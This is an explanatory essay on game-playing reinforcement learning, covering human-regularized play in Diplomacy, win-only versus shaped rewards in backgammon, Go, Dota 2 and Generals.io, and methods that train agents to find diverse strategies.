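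*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why self-play is not enough for Diplomacy. In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whoever the opponent is. But a game that involves cooperation may have countless workable conventions, and people use only a few of them. For example, an agent that learns to communicate with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

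They class *Dota 2* with the two-player games because teammates in OpenAI's system share all their information. An agent that controls a whole team can ignore human customs without confusing anyone on its side. The argument would be different for an agent with four human teammates, who might expect it to stay in its usual lane.

Earlier *Diplomacy* agents illustrate the problem. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019) trained an agent on more than 150,000 human games, then through self-play. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, self-play made it stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people. In 2021, an agent called DORA learned from scratch. It became superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game it played well with copies of itself and poorly with six human-like players. Training DORA on human play first helped, but self-play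 still moved it away from human conventions.

Bakhtin and colleagues therefore kept the agent close to human play throughout training. Player i tries to maximise

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

The first term is the player's expected reward when it follows policy πᵢ and the others follow π₋ᵢ. The policy τᵢ imitates human players, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far πᵢ departs from it:

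D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / τ(a)]

where the sum runs over the available actions a. D is zero when the two policies are identical, and large when the agent favours actions that people rarely choose. The number λ sets how much this matters compared with reward.

Bakhtin and colleagues draw λ from a range of values when they model the players, because a single λ would treat everyone as equally conventional. Some modeled players therefore stick closely to human custom, while others mainly pursue reward. Their agent, Diplodocus, plays with a low λ, so it is freer to depart from convention when that increases its reward, but it still predicts that others will follow convention.

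Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, and all the players were anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and ranked first and third on an Elo rating. In this setting, the agents stayed close to human play and still beat most of the people they met.

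### Strategies outside the records

The *Diplomacy* objective makes it possible to calculate how strongly such a penalty holds an agent to human play. For a single decision, the best policy chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the action's expected reward. Suppose there are three plans. People use an ordinary plan in 70% of games, a less common one in 29.9%, and a rare one in 0.1%. Their expected rewards are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65, so the rare plan is the best. The table gives how often the agent would choose each plan.

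| λ | Ordinary plan | Less common plan | Rare plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 41% | 0.4% |
| 0.02 | 11% | 59% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 1.3% | 98.6% |

A strong penalty preserves the mix of human strategies, including the less common plan, while a weaker one lets the agent move towards whatever earns the most. If people never use a plan, τ is zero and the agent never chooses that plan at any positive λ. A neural network trained on human games seldom gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but the penalty is still large for a strategy that requires many unusual actions in a row.

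The calculation also assumes that the agent already knows how good each plan is. It has to try a plan to learn this, but a reward for resembling recorded games encourages it to try only plans in the records. Even ROA-Star's exploiters for neglected strategies choose from 193 strategies that people have played.

Agents trained this way can still find unusual strategies, because they are also rewarded for winning. In a live match in June 2020, SCC beat the professional player TIME with a mass of Vikings, aircraft that can also land and fight on the ground. Wang and colleagues write that people seldom use this strategy, but they do not trace it to any part of the training. It probably did not come from the reward for following human games, since few of those games would have contained it. The reward for winning and the league's opponents are more plausible sources. Some players have since taken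 up the strategy, so later agents could learn it from newer replays.

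## Training on winning alone, or on bonuses that fade

An agent rewarded for following recorded games gets little reward for trying a plan that nobody has played. Designers can drop the human guidance and reward only the result. In backgammon and Go, programs trained this way abandoned some expert habits and rediscovered others.

### Backgammon and Go

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro, learned by playing against itself, with the result of each game as its only feedback. Tesauro described it in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995). Its neural network estimated the chance of winning from any position, and after each turn, training moved the previous estimate a little towards the new one. If V(s) is the estimate before the turn and V(s′) the estimate after it, the simplest form of the update is

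V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]

where α is a small number that sets the size of the correction. After the last turn, the actual result replaces V(s′). Over many games, information about who won spreads backwards from the final positions to the opening. The part in brackets has the same form as an undiscounted potential-based bonus, since it is a change in a score of the position. But the program learned this score from results, where a designer would have written it by hand.

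At the time, the standard expert play for the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 was to move a piece from the six point to the five point, where it stood alone. This move, called slotting, builds a strong position if the opponent fails to hit the lone piece, but loses ground if the opponent hits it. TD-Gammon rated using the 1 to advance one of its two rearmost pieces higher. Tournament players tried the program's move, did well with it, and largely gave up slotting, although some later went back to it for the 2-1 roll. Much of TD-Gammon's play still matched that of people. Within a few thousand games, it had learned to hit exposed pieces, keep its own pieces safe and build new points.

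The first version of TD-Gammon received only the raw board position, and it played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert moves. Later, stronger versions also received features of the position that experts consider important, so TD-Gammon used human knowledge as input, though never as a reward.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero from random play, with a reward only for winning or losing. They also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. The human-trained network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting experts, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. During training, AlphaGo Zero found several of the standard corner sequences that human players use, and later favored variations new to human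 players. It was slow to learn ladders, a simple chase that beginners are taught in their first lessons.

The human-trained network only imitated, so its defeat shows the limits of copying, not that human games would hold back an agent that keeps learning. Earlier versions of AlphaGo did keep learning through self-play, and AlphaGo Zero beat one of them 100 games to 0, but their networks also differed in design. AlphaGo learned from human games, but its reward, like AlphaGo Zero's, was for winning, so neither comparison tests the effect of removing bonuses.

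Backgammon and Go also suit training on wins alone. Random moves in backgammon eventually take all of one side's pieces off the board, and a finished game of Go has a winner however badly it was played. An untrained program therefore has a result to learn from in its first game.

### OpenAI Five without its bonuses

For a small *Dota 2* run that rewarded only winning, OpenAI lengthened the time horizon to an hour, so a win 45 minutes away still counted for 47% of its value.

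The agent trained only on winning reached a rating of 155 on TrueSkill, a rating system for players. On OpenAI's scale, a random agent rates 0, and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. A scripted bot rated about 100, so the agent would have beaten it almost every time. Bonuses based on human play are therefore not necessary for an agent to play *Dota 2* competently.

Rewards built from common human play seem to help. The win-only agent had a weaker early game and learned more slowly than agents with the usual reward. Part of the slowdown may have come from the longer horizon, which makes returns noisier. The main OpenAI Five agent passed a rating of 200 early in its training and would have beaten the win-only agent nearly every time. OpenAI did not continue the win-only run to that level, so nobody knows what strategy it would have reached.

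### Two agents for Generals.io

In *Generals.io*, researchers have taken win-only training much further. The agent in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* learned with potential-based bonuses. Its potential was

Φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles

where each term is the logarithm of the agent's total divided by the opponent's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

Straka (2026) reports in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* that, before the team added these bonuses, the agent's aggressive style took it from about 150th place on the public ladder into the top 100. It still lost to players who could defend and build a lasting advantage. Straka regards the style as a local optimum that the agent could not leave with so little training. Agents trained with bonuses took more land and sometimes captured a castle, which the agent trained without them never did.

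Changing the three weights in the potential produced what Straka calls "visibly different players". One expanded harder, another hoarded its army, and another went for castles. The bonuses cancel over a game, so the weights should not affect which strategy is best. The agents must therefore have differed because none had finished learning. A designer's preferences can thus shape an agent's style in practice, even through bonuses that cancel exactly.

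The team started a pool of opponents with three agents trained with different weights. An agent trained against this pool won 70.2% of its games against the earlier agent with bonuses. Against the agent that only imitated people, the new agent and the earlier one each won 73.6% of their games.

The second agent, by Straka and colleagues, started from random play and learned from wins and losses alone. It played on the public ladder for two months, from April to June 2026, and ranked first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped that period. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It also won 22 of 23 games against the older agent, and lost the other because of a connection failure.

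But the reward was only one of many changes between the two agents.

| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Imitation of 16,320 human games | Random play |
| Reward | Winning, plus potential-based bonuses | Winning only |
| Opponents | Pool of three earlier agents | Current version of itself |
| Network | Convolutional | Transformer |
| Final training run | 36 hours on one GPU | Seven days on four GPUs |
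| Best ladder result | Top 25 | First |

The two agents differed even more in experience than in computing time. The first learned from about 143 million samples of play, and the second generated several hundred times as many. The older simulator ran on ordinary processors at about 3,500 turns a second. Straka and colleagues rewrote it to run on a graphics processor, where it reached over 40 million turns a second with random moves.

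Self-play also adjusted only the last layers of the first agent's network. The aggressive style that appeared without bonuses may therefore have come from too little practice, the imitation the agent started with, or a network that could hardly change. This makes the style poor evidence that a win-only reward leads to aggression.

### How a win-only reward reaches each move

The second agent's self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average, yet it received useful feedback much sooner than that. Like TD-Gammon, it learned to predict the result from the current position. Training then judged each move by its *advantage*, meaning how much better things went than the agent had predicted. Before the end of the game, with no bonuses and no discounting, the advantage of a move at turn t is

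A = [V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)] + λ[V(sₜ₊₂) − V(sₜ₊₁)] + λ²[V(sₜ₊₃) − V(sₜ₊₂)] + …

with λ set to 0.9. A change in the predicted result ten turns after the move counts for 35% as much as an immediate change, and one fifty turns later for about half a per cent. Most of the feedback on a move thus comes from the next few dozen turns.

The weakness of this method is that it relies on the agent's own predictions. Even without human bonuses, if the agent wrongly expects to lose after capturing a castle, training will discourage the capture until enough games have corrected the prediction.

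Straka and colleagues got training started by placing the bases 2 to 6 steps apart, then increased the distance in stages to between 17 and 28 steps. The agent moved to the next stage once it won at least 60% of 512 games against an opponent making random moves.

This curriculum adds nothing to the reward, but it could still influence strategy. When the bases are only a few steps apart, an immediate attack is probably the best plan, so early training favours aggression. Long training at full distance should correct this, though the study does not test whether it did.

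The reward was undiscounted because, as Straka explains, a discounted agent stalls in lost positions to delay the penalty for losing, when it should gamble on a comeback. In winning positions, it rushes and takes needless risks.

### What the bonuses contributed

To isolate the effect of the reward, Straka and colleagues did eight smaller training runs, four with a win-only reward and four with potential-based bonuses added. Everything else, including the curriculum, was the same. They set the potential to zero at the end of each game, as the guarantee requires.

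The runs with bonuses were slightly behind at first, then pulled ahead. After 24 hours they led by about 150 Elo points and won 75% of direct games. After 48 hours their average lead had shrunk to about 90 points, and they won 65%. By then two of the four pairs were level, while in the other two the run with bonuses still led by 152 and 219 points.

Straka and colleagues expect the lead to shrink further with more training, but they did not test this. Their final agent trained on roughly ten times as many turns as these runs, and they did not train a counterpart with bonuses at that scale. Straka's own account describes an earlier test in which agents with bonuses improved slowly and then got worse. The eight-run comparison is better evidence because it had four runs for each reward, and it showed no such decline in 48 hours.

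It also used a different potential from the 2025 agent's. Castles, which had carried the largest weight, were missing, leaving only army and land:

Φ = 0.3 × ln(a/a′)/ln 1.6 + 0.3 × ln(l/l′)/ln 1.3

Here a and l are the agent's army and land, a′ and l′ are the opponent's, and each fraction is limited to between −1 and 1. Suppose both players have 150 units and 40 cells, and the agent spends 45 units on a castle. Its army term falls by 0.23 and its land term rises by 0.03, so it immediately loses about 0.2 points, compared with the 1 point it gets for a win. The loss cancels out by the end of the game, but an agent that hasn't learned this yet has a reason to avoid castles. The 2025 bonuses encouraged agents to take castles, so the newer comparison does not repeat the older one.

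None of these tests measured how many strategies the agents had. An agent with a single rigid plan could also top the ladder if it executed that plan very well. Mithraaaa, whom the game's community considers its best player ever, knew the opponent was a bot and still won only 67 of 256 games, which is some evidence that the agent's play was not easy to exploit. But by the time Straka wrote the online account, the agent had slipped to second place, and others were building on the released code, some arguably with stronger results.

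The network clearly uses information about its opponent. Straka and colleagues found that one part of it concentrates on the area where the enemy base is likely to be. After first contact but before the agent had seen the base, this part pointed to within one patch of it on 79% of turns, compared with 12% for a random guess. These results don't show whether the agent changes its plan in response. The replays of its rated games are public, so researchers could start by checking whether it captures castles more often against players who are expanding.

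### Fading the bonuses

A designer who can't afford to start with wins alone can begin with bonuses and reduce them during training. In the simplest version, the reward is

r = win reward + w × bonuses

and w falls gradually to zero. Researchers call this *annealing*. OpenAI Five's bonuses, by contrast, shrank only within each match.

Annealing has worked in competition. In *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (2024), Scott Goodfriend describes RAISocketAI, the first deep reinforcement learning agent to win the annual competition in microRTS, a small real-time strategy game for research. Its training began mostly on shaped rewards and then shifted to rewards based on winning and losing. Fine-tuning on particular maps also contributed a great deal to the win, so the result can't be credited to annealing alone.

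The agent may settle on a strategy before the bonuses are gone. In the invented arena game from earlier, the conventional plan had the higher return whenever w was above 1/6. If w falls steadily from 1 to 0, then for five-sixths of that time the agent learns to prefer the plan that wins less. By the time the alternative has the higher return, the agent may rarely try it.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the agent chooses the alternative with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and training adjusts the number z. The expected return then rises with z at the rate

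p(1 − p) × (return of the alternative − return of the conventional plan)

Once the bonuses are gone, the returns differ by half a point. If the agent still tries the alternative in half its games, learning starts at a rate of 0.125. If it tries the alternative in one game out of 1,000, the rate is about 0.0005, or 250 times slower. Random variation in training could easily outweigh such a small effect.

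Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025), in *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, found that abruptly replacing a helpful reward with the true one midway through training could destabilise learning. The effect was strongest in agents that estimate the value of each action, presumably because their estimates were still based on the old reward.

### Learning from a helper's games

In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) train the final agent on the true reward only, and a helper on a shaped reward that includes the bonuses. Both learn from the same games, but at first the helper chooses most of the moves, so the final agent sees far more successful play than it could produce alone.

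At each step, the helper chooses the action with probability ε; otherwise, the main agent does. Huang and Ontañón hold ε at 0.95 for a set period, then lower it steadily. In most versions, ε reaches zero and the main agent plays alone.

The main agent often learns from actions it did not choose. To correct for this, training weights each action by the main agent's probability of choosing it, divided by the acting agent's probability of choosing it. If the helper picked an attack with probability 0.5 and the main agent would have picked it with probability 0.1, the weight is 0.2. The algorithm also limits how far one update can change the policy.

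Huang and Ontañón tested this in microRTS. In one task, the true reward was 1 point for each combat unit the agent produced. In another, it was 1 for beating an opponent that moved mostly at random, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The helper's reward in the second task included 5 points for winning, 1 for harvesting a resource and 7 for each combat unit, so producing one combat unit earned more than winning.

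The table gives average scores over ten training runs. Where there are two figures, the second comes from runs in which the agent did not learn from batches of play that had no reward.

| Training | Combat units task | Result against the random opponent |
|---|---|---|
| True reward only | 0.00 / 0.00 | −0.07 / −0.05 |
| Shaped reward only | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Action guidance, short fade | 2.95 / 9.48 | −0.06 / −0.05 |
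| Action guidance, long fade | 8.31 / 6.96 | 0.11 / 0.52 |
| Action guidance, helper keeps half the moves | 9.67 / 9.36 | 0.40 / 0.30 |

With only the true reward, agents learned essentially nothing in either task. Action guidance could match the shaped reward in the first task and beat it in the second, but its results were sensitive to the length of the fade. Even the best score against the random opponent varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The opponent was also weak and the controls were simplified, so the setup was far from a competitive game.

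The agents' behaviour is more informative than their scores. Agents with the shaped reward harvested every resource on the map before producing any combat units, probably because harvesting earned easy points. After a short fade, the main agent harvested and produced units at the same time, and had three combat units by step 890 instead of step 1,410. Huang and Ontañón point out that professional players also harvest and produce units at the same time. The bonus rewarded a sensible human activity but led to play that no good human player would choose, and removing it brought the agent closer to human practice.

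After a long fade, the main agent still harvested first, although it had never received a point for harvesting. It had learned from the helper's games for so long that it kept the helper's order of work. A longer fade made the true reward easier to find in the harder task, but it also gave the main agent more time to pick up the helper's habits, which is the danger of annealing.

A win-only reward favours variety only if the opponents make it useful. Against the random opponent, training on the true reward made play more uniform. Some agents with the shaped reward attacked early with workers and others built up an economy, because several styles earned similar points. The main agents almost always attacked early with workers, which is a good way to beat an opponent that barely defends itself. Discounting gave them a further reason to win quickly.

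### Choosing between policies

Yang and colleagues keep the shaped rewards instead of fading them out. Their method, MATE, trains one policy on the true reward and one on each shaped reward, and every policy learns from all the games. A controller then chooses which policy acts at each step. The controller is trained on the true reward, so it can avoid choosing a shaped-reward policy that loses games.

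One test of MATE used a small *StarCraft* map where the agents control three marines and earn 1 point for winning (the true reward). The shaped reward was for damage alone, with nothing for keeping the marines alive. Agents trained on the shaped reward, alone or added to the true reward, won about half their games. Agents trained on only the true reward did not learn a good policy. Agents trained with MATE won close to 100% of their games, as did those trained with IRAT, an older method that also trains separate policies for the two rewards.

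The enemy marines followed a script, so these results don't show how MATE would cope with opponents that adapt. Yang and colleagues prove that MATE reaches the best policy when the learning method keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, which is impossible in a large game. The design could in principle hold several styles of play and choose among them to suit the opponent, but the experiment used only one shaped reward, which left few options.

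### The price of leaving the bonuses out

An agent rewarded only for winning needs to play a great many games. TD-Gammon's versions played up to 1.5 million training games, and AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in its first three days. The final *Generals.io* run produced about 40 billion turns, or roughly 50 million games. A fast enough simulator made this practical, and the run took 672 GPU-hours.

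*Dota 2* has no such simulator, and each result depends on far more decisions. OpenAI reported in 2019 that OpenAI Five had played the equivalent of 45,000 years, which at 45 minutes a match is around 500 million games. A run of that size trained only on winning would have had ten times as many results to learn from as the *Generals.io* agent, so the number of games was not the obstacle. It might have worked, but the project took ten months even with bonuses, and few organisations could pay for a second attempt.

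Bad luck in exploration can also make training take longer. When Straka and colleagues tested the *Generals.io* agent's method of training only on the quarter of samples with the largest advantages, two of the five runs stayed on an early plateau for about 16 and 20 hours. By then, the other three were far stronger. The five runs differed only in their random starting points. A team that could do only one run might have stopped it on the first day and concluded that the game needed bonuses.

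## Objectives that reward playing differently

A win-only reward leaves out the designer's opinion about how to win, but it gives an agent that already wins little reason to look for another way. A *diversity objective* adds one by rewarding a policy for differing from other policies. In its simplest form, training maximises

J(π) + β × D(π)

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, D(π) is its distance from the policies the designer already has, and β sets how much that distance counts. The designer can also maximise J on condition that D reaches a threshold, or maximise D on condition that J stays above a floor.

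Suppose a designer has a policy that wins 60% of its games. A sound alternative wins 50% and is at a distance of 0.5 from the first policy. A third policy, whose heroes wander aimlessly, wins 10% and is at a distance of 1. If J is the win rate, the sum is highest for the sound alternative when β is between 0.2 and 0.8. A smaller β selects the old policy, and a larger one selects the wandering policy. A threshold on distance selects the sound alternative up to 0.5 and the wandering policy beyond that. A floor on the win rate selects the sound alternative if it is set between 10% and 50%. In each version, the designer can set a number wrongly, and the safe range depends on policies that nobody has found yet.

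Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, warn against setting a minimum return when several agents learn together, because different equilibria can yield very different returns. They also warn that simply adding a bonus for being different to the game's reward can lead to a policy that is not even locally optimal for the game. A permanent bonus of this kind distorts the objective just as a permanent bonus for gold does.

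### What counts as a difference

The easiest way to compare two policies is by their actions, checking whether they choose the same move in the same situation. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can mislead, using the example of an agent that crosses a five-by-five grid from the top left corner to the bottom right.

One policy might alternate between right and down, starting with right, while another does the same starting with down. They differ on all eight moves, yet both cross the middle and are on the same square after every second move. A third policy moves along the top edge and then down the side, never going near the centre. It matches the first policy on four of the eight moves, so a count of differing moves rates it as more similar to the first than the second policy is.

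Fu and colleagues calculated several measures of how far apart routes like these are. One based on actions placed two diagonal routes four times as far apart as a diagonal route and an edge route. One based on the distance between the squares visited placed the diagonal and edge routes twice as far apart as the two diagonals, which matches what a person would see.

Team games make the problem worse. In a football simulation, a defender far from the ball can move randomly without affecting the attack, but a measure based on actions counts each new pattern of movement as a new way of playing.

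Comparing the states that policies visit avoids this, but only if the measure accounts for the distance between states. Otherwise, two routes that share no squares count as completely different, whether they run side by side or along opposite edges.

A designer can also ignore behaviour and compare results. *Effective diversity*, from *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), is

d = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ max(φ(i, j), 0)

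where φ(i, j) is the average result of policy i against policy j, and pᵢ is the share of policy i in the equilibrium of a game in which players may choose only from this population. In the invented strategy game where attack beats expansion, expansion beats defence and defence beats attack, each plan has a share of one third. Three pairings produce a winner, and each adds 1/9, so the diversity is 1/3. Without defence, attack is the only plan worth playing, and the diversity falls to 0. As *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) points out, a population with one dominant policy always scores 0. Ten styles of attack that all draw with one another also score 0, however different they look.

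This measure depends on the opponents available, which is a weakness because two different plans can get the same results against everyone in the population. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) notes that researchers have no consistent definition of diversity, and measures it by both behaviour and results.

### Changing the reward, then changing it back

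A designer who suspects that a reward favours one strategy can train on many versions of that reward. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) start with a reward that is a weighted sum of events. They draw new weights at random and train a separate set of policies on each version. They then score all the policies on the original reward and continue training the best ones on it. The variety comes from the changed weights, so the method does not need to measure how different the policies are.

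Their theory covers the stag hunt, where hunting the stag earns the most points, but only if both hunters do it. In a version where a lone stag hunter loses 100 points, their bound gives ordinary training at most a 2% chance of reaching the cooperative equilibrium. With ten random redraws of the payoffs, there is at least a 99.4% chance that one or more runs will reach it.

Another test of the method used *Monster-Hunt*, a two-agent game on a small grid. An agent gains 2 points for eating an apple and loses 2 for meeting the monster alone. If both agents meet the monster together, each gains 5. With ordinary training, the agents settle on eating apples, because an agent that approaches the monster before its partner has learned to come along loses points.

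Some of the random versions made apples worthless and either removed the penalty for meeting the monster alone or turned it into a reward. Agents trained on these versions learned to cooperate. They usually walked to one square and waited there for the monster, but occasionally they met up and chased it together, which is the best strategy. The full procedure, which includes further training on the original reward, always produced agents that chased the monster together. Six other methods, including some designed to improve exploration, scored lower.

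*Agar.io* is a larger test. Each player controls cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two players can trap fleeing cells more easily by working together, but the larger player may then eat the smaller. Tang and colleagues varied the bonus for eating the other player and how much the two shared their rewards. The table gives average scores on the original reward.

| Training | Players lose points when eaten | No penalty for being eaten |
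|---|---|---|
| Parallel runs on the original reward | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Best policy from the changed rewards | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| The same, after more training on the original reward | 4.3 | 8.9 |

In the setting without a penalty, the best starting point came from a version with no bonus for eating the other player. Its agents learned to hunt together and to let each other eat parts of themselves, which earns the eater points without losing the other player any. Restoring the bonus made them do this more often. A designer would have had trouble guessing that removing the bonus for eating the other player would eventually lead to a strategy that relies on it.

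These are real gains in strength, measured on the original reward and repeated with three random starting points. But both games reward cooperation, and Tang and colleagues chose them because ordinary training gets stuck in them. The gains could be much smaller in a two-sided contest.

The method still directly addresses a reward that favours one strategy. In the invented arena game, the alternative strategy wins more games but has the higher return only when the bonus weight w is below 1/6. If the designer draws w uniformly at random between −1 and 1, 58% of draws fall below that threshold. If every run finds the best plan for its weight, about one in 80 sets of five runs would miss the alternative completely. The designer doesn't need to know in advance which weights are safe, because they can choose which runs to keep by comparing win rates.

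It only reweights events that are already on the designer's list, though, so with OpenAI Five's list it could not directly reward scouting.

A collection of strategies can also be used to train an agent that adapts to its partner. Tang and colleagues trained another *Monster-Hunt* agent with partners drawn at random from the collection, without telling it which partner it had. When they tested it with partners it had not trained with, it changed its plan to suit them. It made 20.9 joint catches and ate 3.3 apples a game with a partner that hunted cooperatively, compared with 2.7 joint catches and 13.6 apples with one that only ate apples.

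*Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that must work with unfamiliar partners. It trains a population of agents on each of several shaped rewards, selects from each population one agent that works well with the rest, and lets the selected agents vote on every action. Voting may suit simple tasks, but in a strategy game it could mix steps from incompatible plans.

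### One new strategy at a time

Zhou and colleagues look for strategies in sequence. They train one policy normally, then train another that has to differ from it, then a third that has to differ from both. For each practice game, they calculate how surprising the new agent's actions would be under an earlier policy πⱼ:

N = −Σ ln πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the action taken in situation sₜ. If the earlier policy would have made each of ten moves with probability 0.9, N is only 1.05. If it would have made five of them with probability 0.05, N is 15.5. With a threshold of 5, the first game is too similar and the second is different enough.

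The agent learns only from the ordinary reward in games that pass the threshold for every earlier policy, and only from the reward for difference in the rest. Once its play differs enough from the earlier policies, the reward for difference therefore disappears and no longer distorts the objective.

In one test, an agent could walk to any of four landmarks, and the smallest and hardest to find carried a 30% larger reward than the largest. Only the switching method learned to reach the smallest. A version that always added the reward for difference at best learned to reach a larger landmark with a smaller reward. In *Monster-Hunt*, 20 rounds of training found four types of strategy: eating apples, waiting in a corner, waiting at an edge, and chasing the monster. Reward randomisation never found the edge strategy. To find the chase, the switching method needed a second incentive in addition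 to the one for unusual actions. This second incentive rewarded the agent for earning points in ways that the earlier policies' records did not predict.

Fu and colleagues took over the sequential approach in a method called SIPO, but replaced actions with distances between states. In one version, a state s costs the new policy

exp(−‖s − s′‖² / 2σ²)

averaged over the states s′ that an earlier policy visited. Standing exactly where the earlier policy stood costs 1, standing a distance σ away costs 0.61, and standing 3σ away costs about 0.01. SIPO also adjusts the weight on difference automatically, raising it while the new policy is too close to an old one and lowering it afterwards.

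Training policies in sequence can let an early choice block good later ones, but Fu and colleagues prove that the loss compared with training them together is limited. If the sequential method requires only half the distance between policies, its policies get at least as much total reward as the best set trained together at the full distance. This is because two policies in that best set cannot both lie within half the distance of the same new policy, so each new policy rules out at most one of them.

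In practice the sequential method was also easier to run. In a test with five landmarks, it found 4.5 on average, while training all the policies together found 2.2.

Fu and colleagues then counted the distinct passing routes each method found in a football simulation. The figures are averages over three runs, and the last column gives the results of repeating ordinary training from different random starting points.

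| Situation | Policies trained | SIPO, better version | Zhou and colleagues' method | Ordinary training, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender | 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Counterattack, full teams | 4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Corner, full teams | 4 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Three attackers against one defender | 10 | 5.7 | 2.3 | not tested |

SIPO's lead over repeated training was slight in the smallest situation and clearer with full teams. Its agents also discovered the one-two, in which a player passes, runs past the defender and receives the ball back. None of the other methods found it in any run. On two small *StarCraft* maps, SIPO's policies visited a slightly more varied set of states than those of Zhou and colleagues.

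The football results show that play became more varied, but not that it became stronger. Fu and colleagues say they fully accept weaker strategies for the sake of diversity, and they leave competitive games to future work. Their agents faced opponents that followed the games' built-in rules and did not learn to exploit anything.

Sequential search could still help with a biased reward. In the invented arena game with w = 1, the first policy would follow the conventional plan, which has the highest return. The next policy would have to play differently, and the alternative plan would be a likely choice. If the designer then ranked the policies by wins, the alternative would rank first. But if the reward favours gold strongly enough, the search might find many other ways of collecting gold before it finds the alternative.

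### Why some games need a population

*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* points out that in games where strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, a player needs several strategies to answer different opponents. If every strategy could be ranked from weakest to strongest, the player would need only the strongest.

*Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, is a common way to build the population. It starts with a few policies, plays them against one another, and tabulates the results. It then finds an equilibrium of the game in which players can choose only from those policies, trains a new policy to beat that equilibrium, adds the new policy to the population, and repeats. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023) adds a diversity term that rewards each new policy during training for widening the range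 of play that mixtures of the population can produce. The paper proves that when this process converges, the result is an equilibrium of the full game.

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly measures whether a new policy is useful by its effect on *population exploitability*, which is the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture of the population's policies. In the attack, expansion and defence game, a population that contains only attack has a population exploitability of 1, because defence beats it every time. Adding a second style of attack leaves it at 1, even if the two styles look different on screen. Adding defence lowers it to 1/3, which the player achieves by attacking in a third of games and defending in the rest. Adding expansion as well lowers it to 0.

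Their method trains several candidates in each round, estimates how exploitable the population would be after adding each one, and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. They report lower exploitability than earlier versions of PSRO in several benchmark games, after adding fewer strategies. They also prove that any method that chooses what to train against using only results within the current population will, in some games, either fail or have to add every strategy.

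This method most clearly answers the objection that playing differently doesn't mean playing well, because it rewards a policy for closing gaps that an opponent could exploit, and not for being different. But estimating how well a policy does this requires training further opponents to find those gaps, which is already hard in benchmark games and would take far more computation in *Dota 2*.

### A team of chess players

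Chess has few such cycles at a high level, so it is harder for diversity to be useful there. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested diversity with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess from self-play with a reward only for the result. Their version, AZ_db, is a team of ten players that share one neural network, with an extra input that identifies the player.

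Player 0 earned reward only for results. The other nine also earned a bonus for keeping their pieces, on average, on different squares from those of the most similar teammate. The strength of the bonus was proportional to

1 − (d/ℓ)³

where d is the distance between the two players' average piece positions and ℓ is a distance that the designers chose. The bonus pushes similar players apart, disappears at distance ℓ, and pulls them back together beyond it. A player therefore gains nothing by becoming strange without limit.

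The players developed different habits. One often moved a knight's pawn to make room for a bishop on the long diagonal, and another castled later than the rest. In common openings they chose different moves, all of which human grandmasters have played.

Zahavy and colleagues compared the team with an ordinary AlphaZero trained on the same total number of games. To limit draws, they used 74 opening positions that gave one side a large advantage.

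| Player in the match against AlphaZero | Score | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| Player 0 throughout | 54.25% | 30 |
| Team member with the best record in that opening | 57.18% | 50 |
| Best team member, chosen with hindsight | 58.6% | 60 |

Player 0 received no reward for playing differently and shared its training games with nine other players, yet it became stronger than a program that had all the games to itself. Zahavy and colleagues think more varied training data and opponents explain this. The team gained its extra 20 points with players the researchers had chosen by their results in hundreds of other games against the same opponent from the same opening. The team would have no such record against a new opponent.

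The team of players also attempted puzzles that people had collected because chess programs get them wrong. Every player searched the position, and a rule picked the most promising answer. In the longest training run, the team solved 9.16% more of one set of 200 puzzles than Player 0 did alone, and 1.67% more of a set of about 500. It gained almost nothing on the other three sets. The team uses more computation than Player 0 because every member searches, but in a separate check, different players solved more puzzles than Player 0 did with the same number of repeated attempts.

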